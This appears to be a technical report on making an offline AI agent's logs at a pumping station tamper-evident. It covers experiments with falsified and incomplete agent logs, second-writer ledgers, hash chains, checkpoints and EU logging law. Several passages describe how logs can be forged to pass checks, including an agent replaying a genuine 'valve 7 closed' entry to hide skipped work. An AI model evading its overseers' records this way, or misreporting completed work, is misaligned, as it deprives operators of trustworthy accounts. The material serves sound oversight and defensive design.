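Advani found that a model may argue in its reasoning that an action should have worked without checking whether it did. Readers can also take such text at face value. In one test, Dai and colleagues made an agent's software insert a sentence that the model had never produced. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the run, it quoted the inserted sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

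The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping for diagnosis. If the agent closed the wrong valve, its reasoning may show that it had misread a label. The reasoning belongs in the field for the model's own account, and reviewers should not use it to judge whether a completion report is true.

### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

Leaving out the reasoning does not make the rest of the log independent of the runtime, which also writes the entries for commands and results. Dai and colleagues examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, most of them for coding agents, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not remove them, but the runtime itself wrote that log. The other 13 kept nothing of the kind.

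A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and also found no framework that qualified. Human reviewers checked a sample of the audit's other questions but not this one. The audit did not cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then tested a runtime that falsifies the log it protects. They gave one coding agent, aider, a hash chain, which links each log entry to the one before so that later edits show. They made the software omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified all 28 logs as intact, which was correct because nobody had changed the logs after the software wrote them.

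Logs were also incomplete in some runs without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply and requested a single call, but it logged neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, logs from 19 of 28 runs had gaps from this or a similar cause. Every entry in those logs was accurate, but nothing indicated that others were missing.

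Such gaps were uncommon overall. Of 365 unaltered logs from five coding agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The same fault could still matter at the pumping station. If the model asked to close three valves at once and the runtime silently refused, the log would show only an attempt to close one.

### What readers noticed in altered logs

Dai and colleagues tested whether three language models and a group of human volunteers could spot a false log from its contents. The logs came from five coding agents working on 14 programming tasks. With each log, the readers also received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end, neither of which was written by the agent's software.

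With the logs, the three models correctly identified what had been wrong with the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

Readers were much worse at noticing false entries. The researchers copied 115 logs and removed, altered or invented one entry in each copy. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the copy more often than chance. Readers then saw one log at a time.

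| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Genuine logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also rejected two in five genuine logs. Claude was the best of the four at telling altered logs from genuine ones, but it missed half of the alterations. At a site where someone had altered only one log in 20, about two-thirds of the logs that Claude flagged would be genuine.

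Omissions were even harder to detect. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the logs from the aider test were faithful accounts. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also flagged 5 of the 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek did worse than chance, flagging 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones.

The models also overestimated the quality of their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label as corroborated any that were not the agent's own words. Software then identified who had written each passage, which showed that the models had overstated the corroborated share by 18 to 55 percentage points. An office that asks a model whether the station's log is well supported may therefore get a confident answer based on little corroboration.

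### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues had better results with a *second writer*, a component outside the agent's control that keeps its own record, which they call a ledger. One part of the ledger held every message between the runtime and the model, and the other held every program the agent started and every file that changed. A separate process wrote the ledger, and the agent's software had no permission to change it.

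Simple software then compared the ledger with the log. It counted items found only in the ledger as omissions, and items found only in the log as inventions or alterations. The software needed 15 to 26 lines of rules for each log format, plus a list of exceptions for text that an agent's software itself legitimately writes.

The cleanest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed every rule before the first run so they could not adjust them to suit the results. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. It also correctly reported calls that SWE-agent had dropped, and it raised no false alarms on the 84 genuine logs. Two more coding agents, run later under the same rules, brought the totals to 116 of 122 alterations detected and no false alarms on 140 genuine logs.

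In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 altered logs, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. It flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. It flagged one after they added more exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading those same logs. A new log format at a pumping station could cause similar false alarms at first.

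The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log passed, because the rules required only that the ledger contain that sentence. The researchers then let each ledger item support only one log entry, and the model's next 50 attempts all failed. An agent at the station might similarly repeat a true "valve 7 closed" from the morning to hide that it skipped an order in the afternoon.

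In one experiment, a small program changed the result of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The model, the log and the record of messages to the model therefore all contained the same false result. The other part of the ledger had stored the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to indicate success or failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it raised no false alarms in 14 comparison runs. Similarly, a faulty valve interface at the station could report "closed" for every valve. Even a perfect copy of everything the model received would repeat the error, but a reading stored by the valve's own controller would reveal it.

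The ledger did not contain the last tool output of a run. That output never goes back to the model, so it was missing from the record of messages, and the other part of the ledger held only the exit code. An edge agent's last tool output may well be the reading that is supposed to confirm the work, so a second writer at the station should store readings as well as commands.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers could check this for the 84 runs because OpenAI held its own copies of all 708 exchanges with the model, and those copies matched the ledger exactly. When a station runs its model locally, no outside company holds such copies.

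All of these runs took place in a sandbox, a closed test environment where a message either passed through or didn't, and none lasted more than seven minutes. At a physical site, a flow meter may drift, or a technician may move a valve by hand. The detection and false-alarm rates therefore don't carry over to physical sites, where no study has measured them.

### Second writers at a pumping station

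The station already has components that could keep a second record. Many controllers at remote utility sites can store timestamped events during an outage and send them later. Each type of component records a different part of the work.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and the valve controllers | Every command, its arguments, and whether the gateway let it through | Whether the equipment moved, and anything a person does at the control panel |
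| Valve controller | Commands received, motor runs, faults and power cuts | Which work order a command belonged to |
| Position sensor | When the valve opened or closed, whoever moved it | Who moved it, and whether water leaks past the closed valve |
| Flow or pressure meter | Whether the flow or pressure changed | Which of several valves or pumps caused the change |
| Camera | How the equipment looked at a given time | Anything outside the frame or inside a casing |

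Records from the gateway, the controller and the position sensor can together help identify the fault behind a false report of "valve 7 closed". If the gateway has no record of a command for valve 7, the agent never attempted the task. If the gateway passed the command on but the controller has no record of it, the command was lost between them or the controller had no power. If the controller ran the motor but the position sensor still reads "open", the valve is probably stuck.

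The entries are useful only if they can be matched with each other. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, proposes that every participant in a task write its own audit record and that each message carry shared context, so that someone can link the records later. The gateway could attach an order number to each message for this purpose. A simple valve controller may have nowhere to store that number, so a checker would have to match its entries by valve and time. The station should therefore record how far apart the components' clocks are.

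A component counts as a second writer only if its record reaches the office without passing through the agent's software. If the runtime reads the position sensor and writes the value into its own log, the station still has only one writer.

Second writers also differ in how independent they are of the agent. Three conditions cover most of the difference:

- **Separate hardware.** A crash or break-in on the agent's computer does not affect the other record.
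- **Separate keys.** The agent's software has no password or signing key with which it could write to the other record or forge an entry.
- **Separate administrators.** No single person can change both records.

| Arrangement | Hardware | Keys | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log with a hash chain | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Gateway running as a protected process on the agent's computer | Shared | Separate | Shared |
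| Gateway or controller on its own device, under the same technical team | Separate | Separate | Shared |
| Flow meter that another company owns and reads | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The operator can choose the grade according to what it fears. Separate keys are enough to catch an agent that reports work it didn't do. Separate hardware helps if someone breaks into the site computer. Only separate administrators help in a dispute between the water company and an outside party, such as an insurer or regulator, because the company could otherwise have edited both records. Dai and colleagues' ledger had separate keys but the same operator, while OpenAI's copies had a separate administrator.

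Components that appear independent in a design can still fail for the same reason. A gateway and a controller with separate keys may share a power supply, so one power cut stops both. Two position sensors from the same batch may fail in the same way.

There are some things that no second writer can record. In the two visual inspections, the gateway can record that a photograph reached the agent, but not whether the model examined it or judged the pump casing correctly. The only remedy is to keep the photograph so that a person can look at it. These devices also cannot record why the agent chose an action. If it closed the right valve for a bad reason, no record at the station will show a problem.

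### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water. The pumping station's agent may fall into this category, depending on its role. An operator might argue that it isn't a safety component because the logic controllers keep the plant safe.

The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate (Article 12). The provider, the company that develops or sells the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). So must the deployer, the organization using the system (Article 26). If the agent runs on site, the water company would probably control most of the logs.

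These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

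Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. A station that installed its agent in 2026 might therefore have no duty to log until it replaced the model, and perhaps not even then if the change was minor.

None of the three articles requires anything other than the runtime to write the log. A runtime's log of its own activity could therefore satisfy them, even with silent gaps like those Dai and colleagues found in SWE-agent's log.

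The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Council's text requires them to reflect Article 19 of the Act and the section that contains Article 12. It does not list Article 26, so the deployer's duty to keep logs may not carry over.

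The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also imposes logging duties. As adopted in 2023, it requires machinery to collect evidence of interventions in its safety software. A log of these interventions and of the safety software's versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Machinery whose behavior can evolve by itself must also record its software's safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for one year. Authorities may use these two logs only to check compliance with the regulation, so an operator would still need its own record to establish what the agent did.

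The technical standards that would specify the details are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support Article 12 directly. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for national comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave about six months before the December 2027 deadline, so an operator designing a log now has to work from drafts.

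### How long to keep the record

If the station writes 5,000 entries a day, sensor readings and actions included, and each takes up 2 kilobytes, the log grows by 10 megabytes a day, or 300 megabytes in 30 days. Six months of entries would need about 1.8 gigabytes and five years about 18, which would fit on a cheap memory card. A second writer increases the storage needed. The ledger in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, and took up 2.78 times their space as actually stored.

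Images take far more room. Over 30 days, fifty 2-megabyte photographs a day would fill 3 gigabytes, and continuous video at one megabit per second would fill about 324 gigabytes. A station could instead save a photograph before and after each command, plus any needed for inspections.

Saving space is therefore a poor reason to delete text entries early, but protecting privacy can be a good one. The cameras will film technicians, and an entry that names the person who reopened a valve also records where that person was at the time. Over several months, such entries could add up to an attendance record that nobody agreed to. EU data protection law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where that law provides otherwise. Nian and colleagues likewise treat privacy as a limit on how an operator may collect,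 keep and redact evidence.

The operator can reduce the conflict by storing personal details separately. The log entry would hold a code for the technician and a hash of the photograph. The names and photographs would go into another store with an earlier deletion date. After the station deletes a photograph, the entry still shows that one existed, and anyone with a copy can prove that it is the same image. But the hash can't show what was in the picture, so the office should look at the inspection photographs before they are deleted. Afterward, it will have only the agent's report that the pump casing was sound.

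Deletion dates also have to allow for the time a site spends offline. On a ship out of contact for five weeks, a 30-day limit that started when the software wrote each entry would delete the first five days of entries before anyone ashore could read them. The site should keep every entry until the central system confirms it has a complete copy, and start the countdown then.

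## Making the local record tamper-evident

Until the central system has a complete copy, the only full log of the outage is on the station's own computer. Someone could change it before the link returns at 16:00. Four parties have the opportunity:

- An outside intruder may have broken into the site computer. The outage blocks new remote commands, but a program that the intruder planted earlier keeps running.
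- An administrator at the water company has the passwords to the site computer and may want to hide a mistake from a regulator or an insurer.
- The agent's own software may have permission to edit files, including the log.
- A person with the device in hand can remove its storage card, copy any secret key on it, or overwrite the card with an earlier copy.

Schneier and Kelsey explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that, without a fast, reliable link, no method can protect entries written after someone takes control of the station's computer, because from then on the computer writes whatever that person wants. Deletions also can't be detected until the station is back in contact. With a fast, reliable link, the station could send each entry to the office as soon as it wrote it.

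### Linking the entries in a hash chain

A *hash chain* is a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If e(i) is entry number i and H is a hash function, then:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), e(i))

The chain begins from an agreed value, h(0). A toy version that anyone can check by hand, and which is completely insecure, replaces H with simple arithmetic:

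h(i) = (31 × h(i − 1) + e(i)) mod 97

Here "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. With h(0) = 7 and the entries 12, 45 and 30, the fingerprints are:

1. 31 × 7 + 12 = 229, which leaves 35.
2. 31 × 35 + 45 = 1,130, which leaves 63.
3. 31 × 63 + 30 = 1,983, which leaves 43.

Suppose someone changes the second entry from 45 to 46 and leaves the fingerprints unchanged. A checker who recalculates the chain gets 64 where the log has 63, and a final value of 74 where the log has 43.

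The toy is insecure because a different entry with the same fingerprint is easy to find. Replacing 45 with 142 gives 63 again, so the change would go undetected. Real logs use a secure hash function, such as SHA-256, which rules out such substitutions in practice.

Even with a secure function, two kinds of tampering can go undetected. Someone could delete the last entry, which leaves a valid chain ending in 63. Someone could also change 45 to 46, recalculate the later fingerprints and replace the originals with 64 and 74, which also leaves a valid chain. To detect either change, the checker has to know from a source that the person tampering couldn't alter that the chain should end in 43. That source can be a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint held by a party that cannot rewrite the log.

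### Signatures and erased keys

The station could sign each new fingerprint with a secret key. An intruder who recalculated the chain would also need the key to sign the result. But if the key is on the site computer, anyone who fully controls that computer can use it. Signatures also don't reveal whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log. In the toy example, the station would have signed 63 before it wrote the third entry, so that signature would still be valid if the third entry were deleted.

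Schneier and Kelsey's method limits the damage by changing the key after every entry:

1. Before the log begins, the station and the office share a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the software extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a *message authentication code* from the new fingerprint. This code works like a signature, except that the same secret key both creates it and checks it.
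3. The software hashes the key to produce the next key, then erases the old one.

Nobody can feasibly run a hash backward, so the current key doesn't reveal earlier ones. The office still has the starting key and can compute any later key from it. If an intruder takes over at 13:00, just after entry 900, the site computer contains only the key for entry 901. The intruder can forge entries from 901 onward, but the office can detect any change to the first 900. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity.

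But the office may not know when the break-in happened, so it may not know which entries the method protects. An intruder can leave the old entries alone and continue the log. Schneier and Kelsey add that a careful intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would lead investigators to trust several hours of forged entries.

The method also depends on the computer actually erasing old keys. Flash memory often writes new data to a different location and leaves the old data in place for a while, and a backup may include keys the software has since deleted. Someone with physical access to the device might recover these old keys.

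A shared key also causes a problem in a dispute, because the office has the starting key and could compute every later key and forge the whole log without an insurer being able to tell. According to Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), shared-key schemes can't support public auditing for this kind of reason, while schemes based on public-key signatures require a lot of computation from both the logging machine and the checker. Holt and Seamons (2005) show in *Logcrypt* how to separate creating a log from verifying it, so an outside party can check entries without being able to write them. The extra computation matters for a battery-powered sensor, but a computer that can run a language model can easily sign 5,000 entries a day.

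### An internet draft that leaves results out of the chain

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard file format for records of this kind. The name stands for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, but the document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version expires in March 2027. W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group, which Stone co-chairs, is using an earlier version as a starting point for discussion.

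An AIVS file bundles the agent's log with a signature, a public key, a description and a short program that checks the log. The program needs only Python, a common programming language, and works without a network connection, so a technician could run it at the station during an outage.

The draft's hash chain has a serious gap because each fingerprint leaves out the action's inputs, its outputs and any error message. It covers only the entry number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous fingerprint. Stone left the other fields out deliberately, so that software can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But someone could also change "valve 7" to "valve 8", or "open" to "closed", and the chain and signature would still verify. This contradicts the draft's claim elsewhere that a change to any field is detectable.

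A format can allow entries to be shortened and still make such changes detectable. The software would hash the full inputs and outputs and include those hashes in the chained entry, so the hashes would remain if it later deleted the text.

The draft's instructions for checking a file have another gap. They include steps for verifying each entry's fingerprint and then the signature on the session's overall fingerprint, but no step for recalculating the overall fingerprint from the entries. A program that followed the instructions literally would accept a log missing its last ten entries if the file kept its original signature.

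The public key comes in the same file as the log, so a forger could sign a new log with a new key and include that key instead. Stone acknowledges this and recommends a separate registry of keys where it matters. A forger could also supply a checking program that approves everything. The office should use its own copies of the key and the checking program.

### Proving a match without sending the whole log

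To prove that entry 900 belongs to a hash chain with a known final fingerprint, the station has to send a value for every later entry. A *Merkle tree* requires far fewer values. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

In a log of eight entries, the station can prove that entry 3 is present by sending the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The office combines these and compares the result with the root it holds. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* gives a proof size of 3 kilobytes for their prototype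 with 80 million entries, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

A proof that connects an entry to one root doesn't show that the log at 16:00 continues the log the office saw at 10:00. Someone could have rolled the log back to 09:00 and written a different history from there. Crosby and Wallach address this with a *consistency proof*, which shows that the log behind a later root preserves everything an earlier root covered.

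Suppose the office has a root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The station sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The office uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all five to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first three entries have not changed.

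Both proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that anyone who controls a log can change an entry without being detected if they know that nobody will check it.

The pumping station would gain little from a Merkle tree on a good link, because it can send its whole six-hour log. At 5,000 entries a day and 2 kilobytes each, that is about 2.5 megabytes. A ship that logged at the same rate for five weeks would have 175,000 entries, or 350 megabytes. Over a slow satellite link, it could send the root first and then any entry the office asked for, each with a 576-byte proof. Kelsey and Schneier (1999) adapted their own method for low-bandwidth checking in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*.

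### Making checkpoints when the office can't receive them

The last checkpoint reached the office just before 10:00 and protects every entry up to then. The next one cannot arrive until 16:00. If the station relies on an ordinary signing key, someone who gains full control of the computer at 15:50 can rewrite nearly six hours of entries. Four methods can shorten that window.

A secure chip can hold a signing key that never leaves it and a counter that can only rise. At set intervals, the software sends the chip the log's latest fingerprint, and the chip raises the counter and signs the fingerprint together with the new count. Suppose the count has reached 50 and an intruder wants to rewrite the entries behind signature 30. The chip will never sign anything as number 30 again, so the rewritten log can't have a valid signature there. If the chip signs once a minute, an intruder can change at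 most the last minute of entries undetected. Some chips limit how often their counter can rise, which limits how short the interval between signatures can be. Crosby and Wallach caution that any such system depends on protecting the hardware from an attacker with complete physical access.

Devices that can still communicate during an outage can hold checkpoints for each other. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, one device sends its latest fingerprint and the time to another. The second device checks that the time is roughly right, writes both into its own log and replies with its own latest fingerprint, which the first device logs. The station's computer could do this with the valve gateway, or by local radio with a neighboring station. If they exchange fingerprints every ten minutes, the window for undetected changes is ten minutes. The method fails if the same person controls both devices,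 so Schneier and Kelsey suggest keeping parallel logs with several peers.

Write-once media, such as recordable discs or paper printouts, are the only option here that prevents changes to existing entries. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. An entry can still be changed until it is burned or printed. A receipt printer that printed the latest fingerprint every ten minutes would use 36 lines during the outage. The printout could not restore a deleted entry, but it would show that the log had changed, unless somebody at the site removed the paper.

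The fourth option uses a link that is too weak for normal traffic. A fingerprint is 32 bytes, so it fits in a satellite text message. Schneier and Kelsey describe starting a log by reading a shortened fingerprint over the telephone as about 22 digits, 20 of which come from the hash. A technician at the station could do the same each hour, which would leave up to an hour of entries open to undetected changes.

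Shortening the hash weakens it. With 20 digits, someone trying to match an existing fingerprint would need about 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which is a serious obstacle. Someone who could prepare two different logs in advance, to swap them later, would need only about 10<sup>10</sup>, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Twenty digits may therefore be enough against an intruder who gets in after the fingerprint is recorded, but not against a dishonest administrator.

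The next table shows which changes each protection would reveal or prevent, depending on who makes them.

| Protection | Intruder | Administrator | Agent's software | Person with the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Careless edits only | Careless edits only | Careless edits only | Careless edits only |
| Signing key on the site computer | Edits made without the key | Little | Edits, if the agent can't use the key | Little, if the key can be copied |
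| Keys updated and erased | Changes to entries from before the break-in | Little, if the administrator has the starting key | Changes to entries from before the tampering began | Changes to entries from before the theft |
| Secure chip with a counter | Changes to entries already signed | The same, unless the administrator can replace the chip | Changes to entries already signed | Depends on the chip's physical protection |
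| Checkpoints on peer devices | Changes from before the last exchange | Little, if one person runs all the devices | Changes from before the last exchange | The same, unless the person has the peers too |
| Write-once media | Any change to what is already written | The same, unless the administrator visits the site | Any change to what is already written | A missing disc or printout, but not a good replacement |
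| Brief link to the office | Changes from before the last message | Little, if the administrator can edit the office's copy | Changes from before the last message | Changes from before the last message |

Several of these methods use few enough resources to be combined. A station could update its keys after every entry, exchange fingerprints with the gateway every ten minutes and send one to the office whenever any link is available.

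An administrator can get around many of these protections and might even cause the outage. Unplugging the link stops the outside checkpoints and gives someone at the site time to rewrite the log. The telephone or satellite company's record of the connection would help show whether the fault was genuine.

### Power cuts, full storage and wrong clocks

A power cut can leave a half-written entry at the end of the log or erase entries still in the computer's memory. The chain then breaks or stops early, although nobody tampered with it. An attacker can therefore delete the last few entries and then cut the power to make the loss look accidental.

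Van der Veeken (2018) calls this a crash attack in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, a master's thesis on devices that spend long periods without contact, such as military robots behind enemy lines. Earlier designs, including Schneier and Kelsey's, were vulnerable to it. The thesis proposes two schemes that protect the last entry. One stores entries at pseudorandom positions, so an attacker has trouble finding the most recent ones to delete. The other ran on a Raspberry Pi in tests.

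The pumping station can also detect a crash attack by comparing the log with the gateway's record. The runtime logs each command before sending it, so a power cut is unlikely to explain a command that appears only in the gateway's record. If the valve controllers share a power supply with the site computer, their records should also show whether the power failed at that time.

The software also has to survive a power cut partway through changing keys. It should store the entry, then store the new key, then erase the old key. If the power fails between those steps, the old key remains on the computer until the restart, and an intruder who gains access during that time could alter the latest entry. Erasing the old key before storing the new one could leave the station without any usable key. After a restart, the software should add an entry that records the interruption and links to the last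 complete entry.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the log never fills its storage, but continuous video could fill a small drive within days. An attacker could also flood the log with junk so that the software overwrites older entries. Because the station has to keep every text entry until the office has a copy, it should delete video first and reserve some space for the final entries. If the log can't accept another entry, the gateway should refuse new valve commands. The offline limits' exceptions for operations that are dangerous to leave half-finished should apply here too.

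Timestamps are harder to protect because a chain, like the sequence numbers on reports, shows only the order of entries. The agent's software could write "10:40" at noon. The office can still work out a range of times for an entry. An entry that follows the office's last message in the chain was written after that message arrived, and an entry covered by the 16:00 checkpoint was written before 16:00. Checkpoints on peer devices narrow the range if the peers have their own clocks. In Schneier and Kelsey's exchange, a device that disagrees with the other's time logs an error with both times, so the office can later find out when a clock went wrong.

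### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined most of these techniques in a working prototype for agents that take thousands of actions. Each event in its log has eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the exact command that ran
- the observed effects
- the information the agent used
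- the versions of the software
- for delegated work, who asked for it and with what authority

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid logging it.

The recorder puts only a hash of each event's contents and some basic details in the chain. It stores the full contents separately and can encrypt them. An operator can therefore give an auditor the key to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Unlike an AIVS chain, this one would reveal a changed valve number or result.

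After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree from them. It hashes the tree's root M(t) together with the previous combined root to get a new one:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

The recorder then posts R(t) to a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it. If someone deletes a whole batch of 100 events, the next combined root no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead on a computer with an Apple M-series processor, using 10,000 simulated events per run. The median event took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes with ordinary logging, compared with 48 microseconds and 512 bytes with the full recorder. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. A replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern. A site computer would be slower, but the delay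 would matter for a motorized valve only if the computer were thousands of times slower.

To test detection, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. They edited, deleted, and reordered events, and created *forks*, which are alternative histories that branch from the real one.

| Type of tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
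| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% figures arose because the chain revealed tampering at nine of the ten positions and missed it at the last event, just as the toy chain could lose its third entry unnoticed. The chain would have missed almost nothing if the positions had been random, but an agent or administrator trying to hide a recent failure would target the end of the log, where the chain failed every time.

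The Merkle tree closed that gap because the test compared the altered events with a tree that the recorder had already sealed, but someone who controlled the computer could rebuild both the tree and the chain. The researchers accept that detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires a copy stored elsewhere. The fork results show why, since an alternative history is internally consistent and only an outside checkpoint exposes it.

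The structured events also made investigation easier. When the researchers searched an ordinary log for the safety check on a destructive command, 79 events matched and only one was relevant. A search by field in the recorder's log returned only the relevant event. The researchers designed both the failures and the questions, so an investigator with an unfamiliar incident might see less benefit.

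They also compared five ways to anchor a log, meaning to fix its fingerprint so that others can check it later. The comparison is analytical, and they tested only the blockchain method.

| Method | Whom or what a checker must trust | Cost | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | None | Not applicable |
| Signed fingerprint | The holder of the signing key | Negligible | Whose keys to accept |
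| Transparency log, a shared append-only log | The log's operator | Low | Which log to use |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Low | Which authority to use |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain staying available | Medium | Nothing |

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worth its extra cost when two organizations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal checks. A water company usually knows its regulator and insurer in advance and could agree on a timestamping authority with them, so it has little need for a blockchain, even though one would be inexpensive. The researchers estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks, or about $42 a year for the station.

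None of the four outside anchors is available during a network partition. The recorder keeps working when it can't reach the blockchain, but the unprotected window grows until the connection returns. At its normal rate, the station records a batch of 100 events about every 29 minutes, so a six-hour outage would leave about 12 batches without an anchor. The station would therefore still need a secure chip, a peer device or another local checkpoint.

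The recorder also can't log actions that never pass through it. The researchers suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the gateway was running approved software, which would make the gateway harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

### How truck drivers get around sealed recorders

Since 2006, new trucks in the European Union have had to carry a digital tachograph, which keeps a protected offline record of driving and rest times so that inspectors can catch drivers who skip their breaks. A company may leave up to 90 days between downloads from the vehicle. Like the pumping station's log, the record therefore stays for long periods with people who may want to change it.

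The hardware has several protections that a careful operator would choose for an edge agent. A sealed sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a recording unit in the cab. Each driver's smart card keeps a second copy of their activity, and the unit and the card both sign the data that inspectors download. Approved workshops check the seals and calibration every two years.

One well-known fraud leaves the stored record intact. Someone places a strong magnet beside the gearbox sensor. The sensor stops registering movement, and the unit records a rest period while the truck is on the motorway. The signatures are still valid because nobody altered the false data after the unit recorded it. Inspectors have also found more elaborate devices wired between the sensor and the recording unit. At a pumping station, a person could similarly hold a valve's position switch in place so that it always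 read "closed".

European regulators responded by requiring evidence from other sources. Newer tachographs compare the gearbox sensor's signal with an independent motion signal, and the "smart" models fitted to new trucks since 2019 also record satellite positions. If a truck is recorded as parked while it is driving on the motorway, that record now conflicts with the location data.

Smart tachographs can also send a short radio message to inspectors as the truck passes. Under EU Regulation 165/2014, the message includes the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption, any conflict between the motion signals and any clock adjustment. Inspectors use the message to choose which trucks to stop and examine. The regulation doesn't allow authorities to issue fines automatically based on it.

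## Checking reports and records after reconnection

Inspectors who stop a truck because of its radio message still have to compare its records. The pumping station's office faces the same job at 16:00, when the link returns and the agent reports all 20 work orders complete. The office can work through eight steps:

1. Hold any work that depends on the reports.
2. Authenticate the device and its software.
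3. Compare the log with the last checkpoint.
4. Look for gaps, rollbacks and resets.
5. Collect the second writers' records by a separate path.
6. Match the records in both directions.
7. Give each report a verdict.
8. Update the central system.

The central system is updated last because other programs act on its data. If it showed valve 7 as closed at 16:01, a scheduling program could start a pump at 16:02. The steps combine proposals from several researchers, none of whom tested the whole sequence.

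### Holding work and identifying the device

The agent's permissions should not renew automatically when the link returns. The haul truck at Goonyella Riverside began moving again when its connection returned, so the station should keep its offline limits in force until the office lifts them. The office also has to hold its own work, for example by telling a repair crew not to open the pipe below valve 7. If work has already started because of a report, the office should stop it and check that report first.

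*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes a handshake for reconnection. The returning device sends a hash of the last set of rules it accepted and the number of its last receipt. The center replies with the current rules and any receipts the device missed. Queued work continues to verification if no rule change affects it. Otherwise, the device has to redo it.

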